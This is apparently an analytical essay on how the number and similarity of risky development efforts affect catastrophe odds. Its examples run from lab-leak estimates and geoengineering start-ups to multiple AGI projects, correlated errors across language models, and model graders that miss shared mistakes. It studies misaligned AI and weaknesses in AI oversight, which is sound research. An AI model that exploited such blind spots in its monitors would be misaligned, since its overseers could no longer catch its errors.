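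This doesn't make every chance of catastrophe unacceptable, since refusing a technology can be dangerous too. In a reply to Andreessen, the economist John Quiggin (2023) wrote that he was not convinced by predictions of an AI apocalypse. But he had also seen no convincing argument that one couldn't happen, or that it was a smaller concern than the dangers AI might reduce, for example by creating enough prosperity to make nuclear war less likely. He preferred, if possible, to slow development and try to understand the consequences before they became irreversible.

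Andreessen weighs the risks differently, and in his endorsement of *Boom* he praised the book for arguing that humanity's greatest risk is too little progress, not climate change or misaligned AI. Stagnation does cause irreversible harm, since people die waiting for cures. But society usually loses only part of a technology's benefits by delaying it. Suppose a technology would bring the same benefit every year for the next hundred years. Waiting a year gives up one hundredth of the total, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. The dispute is then over whether a delay would reduce the risk that much. It probably would not if developers did no safety work during the year.

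### Liability and insurance

The most direct remedy is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. In the example with an external loss of 1,000, full liability would add an expected cost of 5 and turn the investor's gain of 2 into a loss of 3. But a company can pay only what it has. If it has 50, its expected payment is 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, and the investor still gains 1.75. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent for small companies that could do great damage. Making shareholders pay the rest would strengthen the deterrent, but would also discourage people from investing in harmless companies whose risks they can't judge.

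Compulsory insurance deals with part of this problem. If the company must insure against the whole loss, a fair premium is 5 and nobody will fund it. If it shows that it has cut the probability of disaster to 0.001, the premium falls to 1 and the investor can expect to gain 1. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the company, and the company has a reason to become safer before any accident. Without inspections and premiums that reflect them, insurance could make a company more careless, since the insurer would pay for its mistakes.

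Insurers need data on past losses to set a fair premium, and they have none for a new kind of catastrophe. They also need losses to be small compared with their reserves and not to happen all at once. Nuclear power shows how governments deal with these limits. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American operators of large reactors must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability. If damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the victims, so part of the loss from the worst accidents would fall on taxpayers or the victims.

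Full liability can also stop useful projects. If success would bring users a gain of 60, the company in the example is worth 3 to society even after counting its risk of disaster. But an investor who must bear the whole expected external loss of 5 and receives none of the users' expected gain of 6 will refuse to fund it. A subsidy or a prize for success could make up the difference, though the government would have to estimate both the benefits and the dangers, which is the sort of central judgement that Andreessen distrusts.

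CNAS recommends that legislators settle liability for AI in advance, instead of leaving it to the courts, and encourage a market for AI insurance. It also wants companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, including those from models they use only internally. Disclosure would help insurers set premiums and help investors and customers avoid careless companies. But liability could not compensate victims of a catastrophe that left no functioning courts or solvent companies. Courts could impose extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a danger of larger ones, but only if the smaller accidents happen first.

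### Investors who own stakes in rivals

Investors can also refuse to fund a race. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times, the AI investor Ian Hogarth said he would no longer back companies that contributed to the race for highly capable AI, though he would still fund work on safety and on narrower uses of AI. One investor's refusal has little effect if others supply the money. Hogarth also called for regulation and for turning the leading companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. He disclosed that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, which he thought had invested substantially in safety but was locked in the same race.

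Owning shares in several competitors could give an investor a financial reason to prefer caution. Suppose two AI companies compete for a prize of 100 and each has an equal chance of winning. One of them can hurry, which raises its chance of winning to 70% but adds a 5% chance of a disaster that ruins both. For someone who owns only that company, hurrying raises the expected value of the investment from 50 to 0.95 × 70 = 66.5. For someone who owns both, hurrying lowers the expected value from 100 to 95, because the investor collects the prize whichever company wins.

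Some companies do hold stakes in rival AI developers, but they may have other reasons for doing so. In November 2025 Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells chips to both developers' suppliers, said it would invest up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. CNAS warns that circular financing, in which suppliers invest in customers who then buy from them, may concentrate the AI market further. A supplier with stakes in two rivals loses nothing on those stakes when one overtakes the other, but it sells more if both expand as fast as they can.

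Even an investor who wants the companies to slow down may be unable to make them. A small stake gives little control, and a company may refuse to share its plans with someone who also owns part of its rival. Agreements to compete less could also break competition law and raise prices for customers. And an investor who owns both companies may still ignore the public's losses. If hurrying raised the prize from 100 to 110 but brought a 5% chance of disaster, the companies' expected value would be 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. Because this is more than 100, the investor would accept the risk, even if most of the harm fell on people who owned no shares in either company.

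## How does the chance of a catastrophe change with the number of attempts?

When investors fund ten dangerous attempts instead of one, the chance of a catastrophe rises even if every team is as careful as it would have been alone. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none of n attempts causes a catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for five attempts, 9.6% for ten and 18.2% for twenty. The calculation assumes that the attempts share no flaw that would make them fail together, and that competition doesn't make teams less careful.

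The chance of at least one success levels off much sooner than the chance of a catastrophe. At the earlier success rate of 0.2 per attempt, going from ten attempts to twenty raises the chance of at least one success only from 89% to 99%, but nearly doubles the chance of a catastrophe.

### When is another attempt worth the risk?

If a success is worth 100 to society, however many teams succeed, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the nth attempt adds an expected gain of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ and an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. This calculation leaves out research costs for now and assumes that the two payoffs can be added together.

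| Attempts | Chance of a success | Chance of a catastrophe | Gain from the last attempt | Loss from the last attempt | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 36.0% | 2.0% | 16.0 | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 3.0% | 12.8 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 59.0% | 3.9% | 10.2 | 9.7 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 4.9% | 8.2 | 9.6 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 9.6% | 2.7 | 9.1 | −6.4 |
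| 20 | 98.8% | 18.2% | 0.3 | 8.3 | −83.2 |

The fourth attempt is barely worth adding, and the fifth is not. Making ten attempts is worse than making none, even though each would be worth making if it were the only one.

In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability c, and if V is the value of success and L the loss from a catastrophe, the nth attempt is worth adding as long as

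sV(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ > cL(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

When c is small, the right-hand side stays close to cL, so each attempt adds about the same expected loss. Halving either c or L in the example raises the best number of attempts from four to seven, and cutting c to 0.1% raises it to fourteen. A higher chance of success can raise or lower the best number. The first attempt only breaks even when s is 0.1, while three attempts are best when s is 0.5, because a fourth is seldom needed.

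The result depends most on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe were 10,000 times as bad as success is good, even a single attempt would be worth making only if its chance of causing a catastrophe were below 1 in 50,000. Adding the payoffs also makes parallel development look better than it is, because it assumes people would still benefit from the successful technology after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe destroyed those benefits too, and successes and catastrophes were independent, the best number of attempts in the example would fall from four to three.

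Firms that don't pay for a catastrophe have no reason to stop at the number of attempts that is best for society. If each of the nineteen firms in the earlier free-entry example also had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost other people 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17%. Two attempts would be best for society once the research cost of 5 per attempt is included.

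The danger also strengthens the case for Scherer's alternative of making attempts in sequence. Teams that stop at the first success need five attempts on average and have a 4.8% chance of a catastrophe, about the same as five simultaneous attempts. But they succeed without a catastrophe 95% of the time, compared with 64% for five simultaneous attempts. This approach requires somebody who can make the later teams wait and then tell them to stop once one succeeds. Independent teams with their own investors would have little reason to agree.

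### The unilateralist's curse

Additional actors can also cause harm through deliberate actions that they mistakenly believe are good. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen wild rabbits to Australia for hunting and as a reminder of home. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate how, when any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable opinion of the action decides for everyone.

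In their model, each actor estimates the value of an action for the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One actor will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the general formula for N actors and a harmful action of value V is

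1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average of the five estimates would be a good guide, but the highest one determines what happens. Auctions have a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Requiring everyone's consent produces the opposite error. If the action is worth +1, each actor wrongly rejects it 16% of the time, so five actors who must all agree go ahead only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A rule that let any developer block a proposal would have the same weakness, whether the proposal was to release a useful technology or to adopt a new safety measure.

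With the same five estimates, a majority vote reduces both errors, approving the harmful action and rejecting the good one, to about 3% each. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide brings the error back to 16% but still avoids the unilateralist's curse. Actors who can't communicate can protect themselves by demanding a higher estimate before they act. If harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, with true values averaging zero and a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of carrying out an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

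Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They admit that history gives it mixed support, because dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They add that past societies may have been too deferential, and that the curse may have partly corrected this. That is possible but hard to check. A better reason not to rely on the historical record is that it comes from actions whose damage people survived, so it provides little evidence about actions that could have left no survivors.

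### Pathogen laboratories

In most fields nobody knows the value of c, but research on dangerous viruses at least has some accident data. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and estimated the risk.

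American records of work with dangerous agents show four accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Estimates of the chance that one worker infected with a contagious flu would start a pandemic range from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by these estimates gives an estimated pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

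Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. From this they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year. The range is wide largely because the death rate is unknown. They also noted that the risk might be lower if laboratories have better containment and vaccinated staff, or higher if this research spreads to countries with weaker standards.

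Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments with ferrets in Rotterdam, arrived at a very different figure for his own laboratory. None of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he began with a rate below one per 70,000 person-years. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, then adjusted for his precautions:

- He divided the infection rate by 10 for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs.
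- He reduced it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people having access to the laboratory, this left less than one infection in a million years.
- He divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less than once in 33 billion years.

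Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and made a similar objection to the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs might make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some precautions twice, since many workers in the accident data already had vaccines and treatment. Their strongest point was that some accidents bypass all the precautions at once. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent material out of high containment, wrongly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. Airtight cabinets and quarantine in Rotterdam can't protect a worker elsewhere who unknowingly opens a live sample.

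A one-in-a-million annual chance of such a mistake causing an outbreak would make the figure of 33 billion years irrelevant. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range may still be wrong, since it rests on only four infections, none of them viral. But zero viral infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years is weak evidence of safety, because by a standard statistical rule it is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15% per laboratory-year.

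The number of laboratories matters a great deal on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and hardly at all on Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered ten laboratories working for ten years and found a nearly 20% chance of at least one infected worker. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the same programme would have a 1% to 9.5% chance of causing a pandemic. If Fouchier's estimate applied to every laboratory, even a thousand of them would add almost nothing to the danger. He did not claim that it did, and he supported resuming the work only if other laboratories adopted comparable precautions. If nine laboratories matched his estimate and a tenth had a risk of 0.1% a year, their combined risk would also be about 0.1% a year.

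Later estimates are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite Lynn Klotz's estimate that 14 laboratories working in 2017 with bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals together had a 15.8% chance of at least one release over five years and about a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. It starts from a risk assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific, doubles the American accident risk to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplies by four to cover other countries. Both multipliers are rough assumptions, and Gryphon's analysts said missing data had prevented them from measuring absolute risk.

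Reducing the risk of each attempt can be as useful as reducing the number of attempts. Cohen and colleagues simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original Covid-19 strain. Without routine testing, an outbreak of at least 50 people followed 42% of the time. Testing all laboratory workers once a week reduced this to 20% if the tests were fairly sensitive and isolation was quick, and to 30% if not. Under the better conditions, a shared rule requiring weekly tests at every laboratory would therefore reduce the risk of outbreaks about as much as closing half the laboratories. The simulation assumed that tests never give false alarms, but in practice false alarms would make such a rule more expensive to follow.

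Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the alternative to a dangerous experiment is usually other research. The same money could pay for safer work on flu, vaccines or surveillance. V should then include only the extra benefit over that work, which lowers the best number of dangerous laboratories, possibly to zero.

### Geoengineering start-ups

Solar geoengineering fits the unilateralist's curse better than a model in which each attempt adds a separate chance of an accident, because everyone would be acting on the same atmosphere. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that could each cool the Earth with sulphate particles, where one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

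Two investor-funded companies have since entered the field in quite different ways. Make Sunsets, a small American company, acted without waiting for any government's decision. It released sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere from weather balloons and sold "Cooling Credits" to pay for it. By December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

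Stardust Solutions, founded by three Israeli physicists in 2023, is much better funded. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by the venture firm Lowercarbon Capital. Stardust is developing its own reflective particles and ways to spread them from aircraft and monitor them, and it hopes to sell to governments. In *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, one founder, Yanai Yedvab, told the reporter Marcus that it would be irresponsible not to do the work now. He fears that governments might need the technology in ten years and find that nobody had finished the research.

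Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Critics quoted there, including Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University, thought the company was moving far too fast and disclosing too little about its materials. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity in effect imposes a moratorium on large-scale use but does not explicitly forbid small commercial experiments.

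A company that sells its particles only to governments leaves them to decide whether to release the particles, which is safer than releasing them on its own judgement. But selling them may also increase the number of governments able to release them, because a country that could never have developed the particles could buy them.

Research can also improve the decision. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered particles can help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, halving the actors' errors cuts the chance that at least one of five carries out the harmful action from 58% to 11%. If the same research also raised the number of actors from five to twenty, the chance would be 37%. Whether a start-up makes mistaken use more likely therefore depends on whether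 it spreads knowledge of the technology's effects faster than the ability to use it.

A vote among those able to act may also be unrepresentative. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a technology was a bad idea may have stopped developing it, and would then have no vote. Private discussion among those already involved may have the same problem. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes one such meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Local opponents, by contrast, have sometimes had something close to a veto. Marcus mentions two experiments that were halted after protests, one in California in 2024 and one in Sweden in 2021. If these small tests would have produced valuable knowledge, halting them may have been the opposite error.

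### More draws from the urn

A critic raised the argument from the number of attempts in response to Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's Forethought research note on whether to have a single Western AGI project. The critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. In the critic's view, a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them. A safe AGI's three-month head start over another company's dangerous one would therefore be of little use.

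This differs from the unilateralist's curse because the danger would grow with each project even if every developer agreed that its own project had a 5% chance of ending in disaster. It is also separate from the effects of racing, although the critic thought racing would put more bad balls in the urn and lead people to draw more often. The proposed remedy was to inspect each system carefully, use the aligned ones to improve safety research, and wait before drawing again.

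The critic applied similar reasoning to theft. If spies have a 50% chance of stealing the AI of a single project, they might have a 33% chance against each of three smaller projects, because they must divide their efforts. Their chance of at least one success would still be 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The critic admitted to inventing these numbers. The result also depends on whether a single project would attract more determined spies, as Hadshar and Davidson had suggested it might.

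Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that it wasn't obvious that going from one project to two or three would do harm. She was more worried about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson argued that one responsible company could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that safe development is commercially viable. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

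The critic thought that sharing a solution would probably reduce the danger a great deal but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The critic also thought that evidence of danger would help mainly if a government then stopped the other companies, and considered this a form of centralisation. Davidson used "centralisation" only for a single project. They therefore disagreed partly about what the word means, since a common rule could also limit how many attempts separate companies make.

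Davidson expected that, at the time and for the next few years, one good project would do more good than one bad project would do harm. He thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. He later became more worried about racing and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### Can defence keep up, and who runs the trials?

In a simple model, several projects can be safer than one, but only if safe AIs reliably stop dangerous ones, and the reliability needed rises with the number of projects. Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous AI. If at least one project produces a safe AI, the safe systems stop the dangerous ones with probability q. A single project has a 5% chance of disaster. With two, there is a 0.25% chance that both are dangerous and a 9.5% chance that exactly one is. The total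 chance of disaster is 0.25% + 9.5% × (1 − q), which is less than 5% only if q is above 50%. With three projects q must be above 65%, and with six above 81%.

Defence also has to arrive in time. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a scenario in which very many people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. In another, the safe AGI comes first but can't protect against the unsafe ones that soon follow. She thinks such scenarios are plausible because small teams often reproduce large organisations' results soon afterwards with far fewer resources, and because software is hard to keep secret. If she is right, merging the leading companies would do little to reduce the number of attempts unless it also slowed the people copying them.

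Merging would also achieve little if the new project ran as many dangerous trials as the old ones had. Besides the rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a rate for workers in government laboratories of about one infection per hundred years of full-time work. Suppose ten laboratories with five workers each merge into one with fifty. The merger could remove up to nine-tenths of the danger that comes from a laboratory as a whole, for example from a faulty ventilation system, but none of the danger that comes from each hour somebody handles the virus.

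If five AI companies each carry out two training runs that have a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 9.6%. It is the same if one merged project carries out all ten. The merged project could instead avoid repeating work and carry out only four, which would lower the chance to 3.9%. It could also study each result before starting the next run. But with the computing power of all five companies, it could just as easily carry out twenty, which would raise the chance to 18.2%.

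## Can separate attempts fail together?

Separate teams often use the same methods, suppliers and tests, so a single flaw can make many of them fail at once. In the earlier example, ten independent attempts, each with a 1% risk of failure, had a 9.6% chance of at least one failure and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of all ten failing. If the attempts were so alike that they always failed together, both chances would be 1%.

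Most real cases lie in between. In the table below, part of each attempt's 1% risk comes from a flaw that affects all ten, and the rest comes from faults that arise separately in each attempt.

| Part of the risk that is common | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| One tenth | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is about the same in every row. Correlation changes only whether the failures come separately or together. If society needs only one attempt to survive, even a small common flaw greatly increases the risk of losing them all, because separate faults almost never cause all ten attempts to fail.

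Similar attempts are more likely to fail together, which reduces the overall risk when any single failure would be fatal. If ten laboratories each keep a virus that could start a pandemic, the world is safer if their accidents coincide than if they happen in different years. But when people need at least one attempt to work, as with vaccines, similarity makes the risk greater.

Both effects appear in the earlier example where safe AI systems stop dangerous ones with probability q. Suppose two projects each have a chance p of producing a dangerous AI, and the chance that both do is b. The chance of disaster is

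b + 2(p − b)(1 − q) = 2p(1 − q) + b(2q − 1).

Making the projects more alike raises b, which increases the danger if q is above one half and reduces it if q is below. With p at 5% and q at 80%, the chance of disaster is about 2% for independent projects and 5% for identical ones. With q at 30%, it is 6.9% for independent projects and still 5% for identical ones. Someone who expects good AI to restrain bad AI should therefore want the projects to differ, while someone who doubts it has some reason to want them alike.

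### The regulator's dilemma

Steps that make each member of a group safer can also make the members more alike. Banks are the standard example. Suppose two banks can make two kinds of loan, to farms and to shipping companies. In any year, each kind of loan has a 9% chance of losing a fifth of its value and a 1% chance of losing four fifths, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 15% of its assets.

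If one of two banks lends only to farms and the other only to shipping companies, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two kinds of loan, it fails only if both kinds suffer a small loss or either suffers a large one, which has a probability of 2.8%. No other mix would make a bank safer. But the two banks now hold the same loans, so whenever one fails the other does too, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

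An economy can usually absorb the failure of one bank, because others take over its business. When several banks fail together, the damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures, because there may be no healthy banks left to lend. In this example, specialised banks are better for society if losing both does more than ten times as much damage as losing one. But neither bank would choose to specialise on its own, because that would more than triple its risk of failing. The regulator's dilemma is whether to let every bank make itself as safe as it can or to require some difference between them.

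AI regulators could face a similar choice. Suppose ten developers adopt the same safety test, which cuts each one's chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.5% but leaves them all blind to the same dangers, so that any failure affects all ten. If their failures were previously independent, the chance of at least one drops from 9.6% to 0.5%, while the chance that all ten fail rises from almost nothing to 0.5%. Adopting the test is an excellent choice if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it may be a bad one if society relies on some developers to contain the mistakes of others. Regulators could preserve more variety by setting a level of safety and letting each developer choose how to reach it, though inspectors would find that harder to check.

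### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who plant a single crop can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) compared this to firms that all rely on one algorithm. They showed that this shared reliance can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In the model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own manager rank the applicants or use a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. Suppose one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are useless. Each manager ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When a manager or the algorithm makes a mistake, the excellent applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or last.

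If both firms rely on their own managers, one of them hires the excellent applicant 88% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the chance falls to 85%, because the second firm hires the next name on the same list instead of evaluating the remaining applicants separately. Yet neither firm wants to give up the algorithm. A firm that adopts it alone raises its own chance of getting the excellent applicant from 44% to 50.5% and lowers its rival's to 40.5%. The rival then adopts it too, and both end up with 42.5%.

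Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions. However accurate the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The loss may be small, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But firms can recover from a bad hire, and the same may not be true of a failure in a transformative technology.

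Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that share parts but are not identical. They divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If three employers' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same applicant 0.1% of the time. If they actually do so 1% of the time, the ratio is 10.

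In their experiments, training different systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a simple final step on top of the unchanged shared model than when they adjusted the whole model. If one project built the models and many companies adapted them, the companies would not necessarily inherit all the same failures. How many they avoided would depend on how much they changed the models.

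### How alike are AI systems?

Besides foundation models, AI developers have datasets, software libraries, training algorithms and evaluations in common, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Many developers also buy chips from Nvidia and rent computers from the same few cloud companies, and some of the incidents of 2026 involved the same outside evaluator. A cloud outage can stop many developers' work for a day, while a flaw in a common training method could give many models the same hidden fault.

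Researchers have measured how alike models are mainly by checking whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

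Models from the same company tended to agree more on their mistakes. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If this continues, the leading developers' models may be the least independent.

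*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The models' errors were highly correlated (0.74 to 0.82). The suggested reasons are that the developers train on much of the same internet text, use human feedback in similar ways and build on the same basic architecture. But any group of forecasters would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. Some models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

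Correlation sharply limits what additional forecasters can contribute. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have an average correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as having

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model. Ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the formula even a million would be worth less than 1.5. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 68% of the time, no better than one agent working alone. Several agents can still divide up a task, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right.

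Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program to the same specification, and the computer follows the majority of their outputs. If three versions each fail 1% of the time independently, the majority fails about 0.03% of the time. But separately written programs have failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Programmers with similar training misread instructions in similar ways, and every team can misread an ambiguous specification.

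Language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, but those versions can still fail together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five versions from different models achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement in reliability expected if their failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

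*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that these measurements depend on what counts as normal agreement. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 30% of the time overall. If their errors are related only because the same questions are hard for both, both will be wrong on 13% of the questions, compared with 9% if their errors were completely independent. The extra four percentage points count as monoculture only if researchers don't allow for difficulty.

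That ambiguity matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to someone relying on one model to catch another's mistakes, because the second model fails to help in either case. A more serious limitation is that all these tests concern wrong answers, forecasts or faulty programs, so they don't estimate how often two companies' models would become dangerous at the same time. They do show that counting companies is a poor way to measure independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors compare how the models behave and check whether their measure predicts the failures that matter.

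### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

AI developers increasingly use models to check other models, but when the models are similar, these checks can miss problems. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others without seeing the correct answers. The graders overrated weaker models because they often made the same mistakes, and they sometimes overrated models from their own company even more. They also marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions that the graders themselves had got wrong. A developer could add several such graders and gain much less protection than it expected.

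The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a similar problem at nuclear plants, where many experts wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that adding guards could make the plants less secure.

Several guards may fail together because they share a weakness. If all of them depend on the same alarm, an attacker who disables it defeats the whole force. Adding a safeguard can also create a new danger, since each guard is another person who might help a thief.

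People may also work less carefully when they expect others to catch what they miss. Suppose one inspector working alone finds 90% of faults. Two equally careful and independent inspectors would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes and finds 60%, together they miss 16%, more than the 10% the single inspector missed. In this example, adding a second inspector helps only if each still finds more than about 68%.

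Finally, extra protection can encourage managers to take larger risks. A laboratory that installs a second containment system may decide it can now handle a more dangerous virus. It could end up no safer than before, even if the new system works perfectly.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system to which managers kept adding guards. The simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about common failures, reduced effort and overconfidence. Sagan accepted that more guards might still bring a large benefit, and that his arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. The same applies to AI evaluators. A second evaluator is most valuable if it uses different methods, doesn't see the first one's conclusions before reaching its own, and remains responsible for what it misses.

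### Financial contagion from the AI boom

AI companies can also fail together financially. Unlike a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI, even a severe crash would normally be a systemic failure rather than a catastrophe.

Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run vast data centres, and they are borrowing more of it. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports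 that the Bank estimates the hyperscalers' total financial exposure to AI at $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt.

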